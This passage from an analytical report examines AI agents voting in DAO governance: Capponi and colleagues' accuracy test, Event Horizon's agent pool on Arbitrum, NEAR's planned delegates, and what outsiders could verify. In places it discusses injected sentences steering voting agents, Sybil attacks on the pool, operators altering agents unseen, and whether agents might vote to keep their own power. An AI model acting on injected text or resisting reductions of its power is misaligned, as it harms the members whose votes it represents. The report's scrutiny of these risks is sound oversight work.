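- **Varied models.** Members could choose from several approved models, or the DAO could assign them at random. An injected sentence might then fail on some of them. But each model needs its own audit and, for zero-knowledge proofs, its own integer version. Some members would also get a weaker model.
- **A cap on each model.** A contract could limit the voting power behind one set of weights, instead of only capping each agent. But changing a single parameter gives the model a new hash, so the DAO would have to decide which versions count as the same model. Members who arrive after the cap is full would need another model.
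- **Disclosure.** Each ballot could state which model produced it, so that everyone could see how much depends on one supplier. This would also tell attackers which model to target, and might help them guess secret ballots. Publishing only the total voting power behind each model would give away less.

Different names don't guarantee different models, either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A DAO should therefore measure how often its approved models agree before counting them as separate.

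For large payments, a DAO could also recount the vote without the ballots cast by agents that run the most common model. If the result changes, members would have to confirm the payment themselves in a second vote. The second vote would add at least several days, and a minority could use it to delay a payment that most members want. With secret ballots, the system would have to publish a separate total for each model, which could reveal individual votes when only a few members use a particular model.

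## How AI voters have done in tests and in live use

Capponi and colleagues tested their AI voter on 3,383 proposals that eight DAOs had already decided. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. In May 2026, Xia and colleagues called this the most systematic evaluation to date and took it as a sign that current models can approximate the median voter.

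Most of that 16-point lead depends on how the researchers calculated the average. The 76.6% gives equal weight to everyone who voted at least five times, so someone who voted on six disputed proposals counts as much as someone who voted on 600 routine ones. Capponi and colleagues also break the results down by type of proposal, and averaging those figures over all the proposals gives a human rate of 88.1%. When they weighted agreement by tokens, the agent scored 0.912 and people scored 0.908.

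### A voter who always says yes

An AI voter can easily agree with the result when nearly every proposal passes. In the median vote in this data, 99% of the voting power backed the winning option. Arbitrum's binding votes are just as lopsided. In the seven that Tally lists as carried out between late July 2025 and May 2026, the votes against never reached 1% of the for and against votes combined, so a program that always voted "for" would have matched all seven results.

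The paper does not compare its agent with such a program, but it contains most of the numbers needed to do so. It sorts proposals by whether they involved a change. That label could describe either what the proposal asked for or what the DAO decided. If the label describes the decision, the figures for votes with two options are as follows.

| What the DAO decided | Votes | People matched | Agent matched | Always "yes" |
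|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% | 100% |
| No change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% | 0% |
| All | 2,951 | 89.8% | 94.3% | 86.5% |

On this reading, the agent beats a constant "yes" by about eight percentage points. It got about 254 of the 398 rejections right and the other 144 wrong. Those errors matter because a DAO has the most to gain from a careful voter on proposals that deserve to fail. In a further 71 votes with more than two options and no change, people matched the result more often than the agent did (42.1% against 35.7%).

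If the label instead describes what the proposal asked for, nobody can work out the constant voter's score from these figures. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) uses a clearer scheme, in which a language model labels each option "approve" if it moves the proposal forward, even when the proposal is to cancel something, and "reject" if it keeps things as they are. The paper separates out proposals that offer only one kind of option. Applying this scheme to the 3,383 proposals would give a proper baseline.

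The agent did much worse on close votes. In 156 cases the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power, and the agent picked it 54.2% of the time. For the 118 of these with two options, the rate was 58.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 67%, so the agent may have done no better than a coin toss. The paper concludes that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters in close votes, but it gives no score for human voters in them.

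The results for this group are also odd, which makes the 54.2% unreliable. The options that the agent chose had an average of 45.3% of the tokens behind them, while the winning options had only 37.4%. In an ordinary token vote, no option can have more tokens than the winner, so some of these results must have followed another rule, such as a failed quorum, or the data must contain errors.

### Tallies, prices and remembered results

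The agent could see the state of the vote before choosing, and copying the leading option would have made it look very accurate. Capponi and colleagues tested for this by rerunning it with only the information available when each proposal appeared. It still matched 91.68% of results, compared with 92.45% at the end of voting, and changed its choice on just 134 proposals, so copying the tally explains almost none of the agreement.

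The same check makes another kind of leak less worrying. One of the agent's tools collects prices from three days before a vote to three days after it, so a run on an old proposal could include the market's reaction to the result. The run from the start of each proposal did nearly as well without that information.

GPT-4o mini's training data may have included some of the Snapshot results and forum threads, which are public. The paper's robustness checks don't rule this out, because they don't separate proposals made before the model's training cutoff from those made after it. The weak score on close votes is mild evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised the results should have done well on those votes too.

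A newer model would probably score higher on the same test, but it would also make this problem worse, because more of the old results would be in its training data. A cleaner test would use proposals that are still open and have the agent publish a commitment to its choice before voting starts. Capponi and colleagues plan to try other models and more DAOs.

### Matching the majority and judging well

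Even a perfect match would show only that the agent predicts what DAOs do. If the majority approves a wasteful grant, an agent that also approves it is scored as correct. Such an agent would also be of little use to a member who often disagrees with the majority.

Capponi and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the choices by looking at how markets moved afterwards. In the largest group of votes, the token's price rose after 45.9% of the agent's choices and 45.7% of the DAOs' own. These figures are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the agent's choices are economically valid and not random. A random voter could easily score near one half, and the agent's and DAOs' results had to be similar because most of their choices were the same. In the small group where the agent and DAOs disagreed most, the price rose after 32.0% of the agent's choices and 47.1% of the DAOs'. Token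 prices also move for many reasons unrelated to a vote on fees.

A test with right and wrong answers avoids this difficulty. *CHANCERY* (Irwin and Kaz, 2025), the company-charter test mentioned earlier, bases its questions on 79 real charters and 24 principles of corporate governance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 64.5% right and GPT-4o got 75.2%. An agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools got 76.1%, and the best agent, which acts by writing code, got 78.1%. The agents thus scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o alone. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would give a score of about 50%. These scores are from 2025, and the models tested are now well behind the best.

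Real DAOs face questions like those in CHANCERY. In April 2026 Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, moved its treasury to a wallet that needs four of five keyholders to sign. Its foundation did this without a vote because it feared an attacker could pass a malicious proposal. The bylaws forbid the foundation to allocate or distribute treasury assets without the DAO's approval. Event Horizon's *[GITCOIN] [SECURITY] Emergency Governance*, a copy of the proposal that explained the move, argues that transferring assets to protect them is neither allocation nor distribution. A benchmark can measure whether a model finds the relevant clause, but lawyers could disagree about whether the clause forbids such a transfer.

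### Event Horizon on Arbitrum

The best-documented live trial began as a project for human voters. Event Horizon runs pools of voting power that members of the public can direct. In *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, it asked the Arbitrum DAO to lend its pool the votes of 7 million ARB, the DAO's token, for a year. It wanted to give "tens of thousands of small voters" a reason to take part. The DAO agreed in September 2024. The tokens were worth about $3.5 million at the price Event Horizon used.

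Members voted in an internal poll, and the pool then cast all its tokens for the winning option. To join, they needed a free pass and a credential meant to show that they were real people. Event Horizon never held the tokens. It said the DAO's Multisig Support Service, a group of keyholders, held them and could force the pool to abstain, or return the tokens if the DAO voted for it.

Few people voted through Event Horizon. The team reported an average of about 15 voters on five proposals in October and about 18 in December (Event Horizon, 2024). A delegate who reviewed the record in *Event Horizon Updates*, the team's forum thread, counted 16 per proposal, compared with an earlier estimate of more than 2,600. Many of the 16 were delegates who already had their own votes. With so few voters, eight or nine people could direct one of the DAO's 20 largest blocks of votes.

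The delegate concluded that ordinary users weren't interested in governance, even when offered influence over 7 million tokens. Event Horizon instead concluded from several dozen calls with its users that voting took too much work. Both may be right, since people who won't spend an evening on a forum thread may still answer a few questions once.

### From 15 voters to 150 agents

In early 2025 Event Horizon replaced manual voting with AI agents. A member spent less than two minutes answering a few questions, and the agent then voted on every proposal until told otherwise. Members could preview a vote and tell the agent to change it. Event Horizon announced more than 120 agents within the first couple of weeks and reported more than 150 in its mid-term report.

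The announcement also addressed a Sybil attack from the week before, in which someone used several identities to vote in the pool, apparently as a prank, when only about 30 ballots were cast. Event Horizon blamed a credential requirement that was too low. It blocked VPNs, which hide a user's location, and began watching for many agents from one internet address. The team would also read members' conversations with their agents to look for copies, and could freeze suspicious groups. Event Horizon accepted that this meant more centralisation, but argued that the voting power was a privilege members had not paid for.

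Event Horizon also argued that growth would protect the pool, because an attacker would have to outnumber all the honest agents. But each agent took only two minutes to create, so one person could set up 151 in about five hours, and would need far fewer if the honest agents disagreed. The protection therefore came mainly from the team's monitoring, which outsiders could not check.

How well the agents represented people is also unknown. The team asked whether a DAO would rather have 10 people voting by hand or 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy, but the team's reports contain no measurement of the agents' accuracy. The team suggested asking members follow-up questions and treating continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Continued use is weak evidence when the agent keeps voting by default, because a member who forgot about it would count as satisfied.

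Each agent gave reasons for its votes, but only its own user could read them, while the public got summaries. In one summary, Event Horizon grouped the reasons behind 96 votes on a grant programme, 79 of them in favour, and noted that a handful of the votes against were "forced" on external instruction. Presumably members had overridden their agents, but an outsider could not tell these votes from any the operator had forced.

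Another summary, apparently from before the switch, covers a plan to diversify the treasury. It lists three popular reasons in favour and two objections, each raised by only one voter, yet the pool voted against the plan. Voters who gave no reason may explain this, but the summary contains no totals, so readers can't reconstruct how the pool reached its decision.

### A vote on the voters

Some delegates objected that the DAO had approved the project to bring in people rather than AI agents. In May 2025 the research group L2BEAT put the matter to a vote with L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. Delegates could leave the 7 million ARB in place, reduce it to 100,000 or end the trial. L2BEAT, which had supported the original plan, favoured 100,000 because the agents could then take part without deciding a close vote.

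By then Event Horizon had also promised that the pool would abstain from any contentious vote it was likely to decide. The keyholders had 22 hours after each internal poll to veto the result. These safeguards reduced the danger, but they also removed much of the reason to lend the pool so many tokens. Event Horizon described what remained as an "innocuous experiment".

Delegates argued mostly about consent rather than how well the agents voted. In the proposal's forum thread, several said the switch was promising but wanted the DAO to approve it first. The delegate group SEEDGov asked who controlled the agents, since there were now 187 of them and only 18 people had voted in December.

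The main argument for keeping the 7 million ARB was about quorum rather than AI. Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum and was considering cutting it from 5% to 4.5%. One delegate calculated that removing the pool's tokens would undo about a quarter of the benefit of that cut, although he later changed his mind and backed the reduction. The episode suggests that any DAO with low turnout risks keeping an AI voter because it always votes, whether or not it votes well.

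The 100,000 ARB option won in June 2025, with more than 3% of eligible tokens voted. According to an update in the same thread, the keyholders then began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

The pool had voted for its own reduction by 189 to 25, with three votes for ending the trial and one abstention. Event Horizon had publicly supported the proposal, and its agents read the forum. They may have weighed the arguments, followed their members' wishes or adopted the dominant opinion in the thread. Outsiders can't tell which without the individual prompts and rationales, so the vote doesn't prove that agents won't try to keep power.

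The agents often agreed with one another. On Scroll, another network, Event Horizon reported 160 of 161 ballots in favour of a software upgrade, perhaps because the proposal was uncontroversial. The agents did not approve everything, however. A later poll on paying Arbitrum's delegates split 173 in favour to 187 against, with 11 abstentions. That result also shows the weakness of voting as a bloc, since 15 more agents in favour would have reversed the pool's position. Event Horizon estimates that one person could set up that many in half an hour.

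### Whether the pool still votes

Sources conflict on when the trial ended. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the end at around September 2025, when the one-year delegation expired and the DAO did not renew it. But the pool's own records show 385 ballots in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025), a council election that closed on 3 December 2025, and 371 a week later in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program*, the poll on delegates' pay.

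Turnout then collapsed. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* received one ballot in February 2026, and Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Automate the Consolidation of Idle Funds into the Treasury Management Portfolio* received two in March. Nobody voted in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026), which closed on 8 April, or in the poll on Gitcoin's emergency measures, which closed on 16 April.

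The two accounts are compatible if the delegation expired in September and the agents went on voting in internal polls that no longer directed those tokens. An internal ballot does not show that the pool cast a vote in the DAO. By April 2026 the agents had stopped voting in the internal polls too, unless Event Horizon had moved those polls elsewhere. The operator most likely stopped running the agents, since hundreds of people rarely lose interest in the same two months, and the agents were supposed to keep voting without them. A proof or an attestation could not have kept the agents running, and members would have needed software they could run themselves.

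The blog post also credits more than 200 AI agents with over $204 million in votes, but Event Horizon had reported that total in October 2024, before it had any agents. It says Tally shut down in March 2026, although Tally's site listed an active Arbitrum vote that June.

Event Horizon later claimed, on the forum of the exchange Uniswap, more than $500 million of voting power across about 700 proposals in nine DAOs. Such totals count the same tokens again for every vote. This one averages roughly $700,000 per proposal and includes votes from the period of human voting.

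### NEAR's planned delegates

NEAR had a more ambitious plan, and one closer to verifiable voting. The NEAR Foundation's draft roadmap had three phases: agents would first assist voters, then represent them, and finally make decisions and coordinate people themselves. It scheduled personal "digital twins" for the first quarter of 2026. In a later reply, the roadmap's author narrowed the plan to three products and gave a target date for each:

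- a dashboard to screen proposals, by the end of 2025
- an AI delegate built as a shade agent, the attested design described earlier, by the end of March 2026
- an agent to manage committees and working groups, by the end of June 2026

The author called these dates estimates and expected AI delegates to take years to gain most of the voting power, if they ever did. The roadmap also included a veto that only humans could use and ratings that members would give after each vote to improve their agents.

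House of Stake, the body through which NEAR's token holders vote, changed direction in 2026. Its plan for April to December limits its work to economic matters such as fees, the treasury and the issue of new tokens. The plan describes a smaller team, a faster process for proposals and new committee members, but does not mention AI delegates, not even an early version. NEAR also stopped maintaining the shade agent software after 19 April, so the AI delegate was probably postponed or dropped.

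Demand for delegates of any kind seems limited, judging by House of Stake's own figures. By 23 March, 425 addresses had locked up tokens to vote, and only 139 of them had delegated to someone else. Only 56 had chosen an officially endorsed delegate, and House of Stake suspended the endorsed delegate role. People who lock up tokens are probably keener on voting than most holders, so an AI delegate might appeal more to holders who had not locked up theirs. But they would have to do so before they could delegate, and House of Stake found that people mostly locked up tokens when there was a proposal they cared about.

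### Other AI tools in governance

Most of the other tools help people vote but don't vote themselves. The blog post describes GovGPT, an assistant for the Optimism network that was still running in 2026, and x23.ai, which summarised proposals for 29 DAOs and closed in September 2025 because it could not find a viable business. The post also lists Quack AI among the survivors, with more than 2 million holders of its "Governance Passport", but that number measures sign-ups, and the post gives no count of votes cast by an AI. AgentDAO, described by Xia and colleagues, turns a plain-language request into proposal code.

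Designs for full automation exist on paper. In the last stage of Jansen and Verdot's plan, AI agents modelled on different groups of stakeholders score each proposal, and the DAO accepts the total as final without human review. They expect this to be fast and unbiased, but researchers have measured hidden preferences in similar decisions, so a DAO should not assume the scores will be unbiased.

### What outsiders could check

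Of the agents described here, only Event Horizon's directed a real DAO's votes on a large scale, and they came with the least evidence about the model. NEAR's sample DAO, the tutorial project discussed earlier, came with more evidence but governed nothing of value. The table checks both against the seven claims, along with the agent that Capponi and colleagues tested, which cast no votes. The table omits NEAR's planned delegate because there is no known deployment to check.

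| Claim | Event Horizon on Arbitrum | NEAR's sample DAO | Capponi and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorisation | Partly: the DAO's delegation was public, but it was for human voters, and the people behind the agents were unknown | Partly: the contract records a hash of the manifesto, which its owner sets | Not applicable |
| 2. Model, prompt and code | No: the team's reports name no model | Partly: the agent's code is attested, but not the model | Partly: the prompts are public, but the model is closed |
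| 3. Inputs | No | Mostly: hashes of the proposal and manifesto accompany each vote | Partly: anyone can collect the public data again |
| 4. Output | No | No: the sample does not check the model's attestation | No |
| 5. Rationale | No: only summaries were public | Partly: the text is public, but its source and its effect on the vote are unproven | No |
| 6. Ballot | Partly: the internal tally and the pool's ballot were public, but not the agents' outputs | Yes, if the hardware is secure and the check for approved code is on | Not applicable |
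| 7. Changes and stopping | Partly: keyholders could make the pool abstain, but the operator could change the agents unseen | Partly: new code needs the contract owner's approval | Not applicable |
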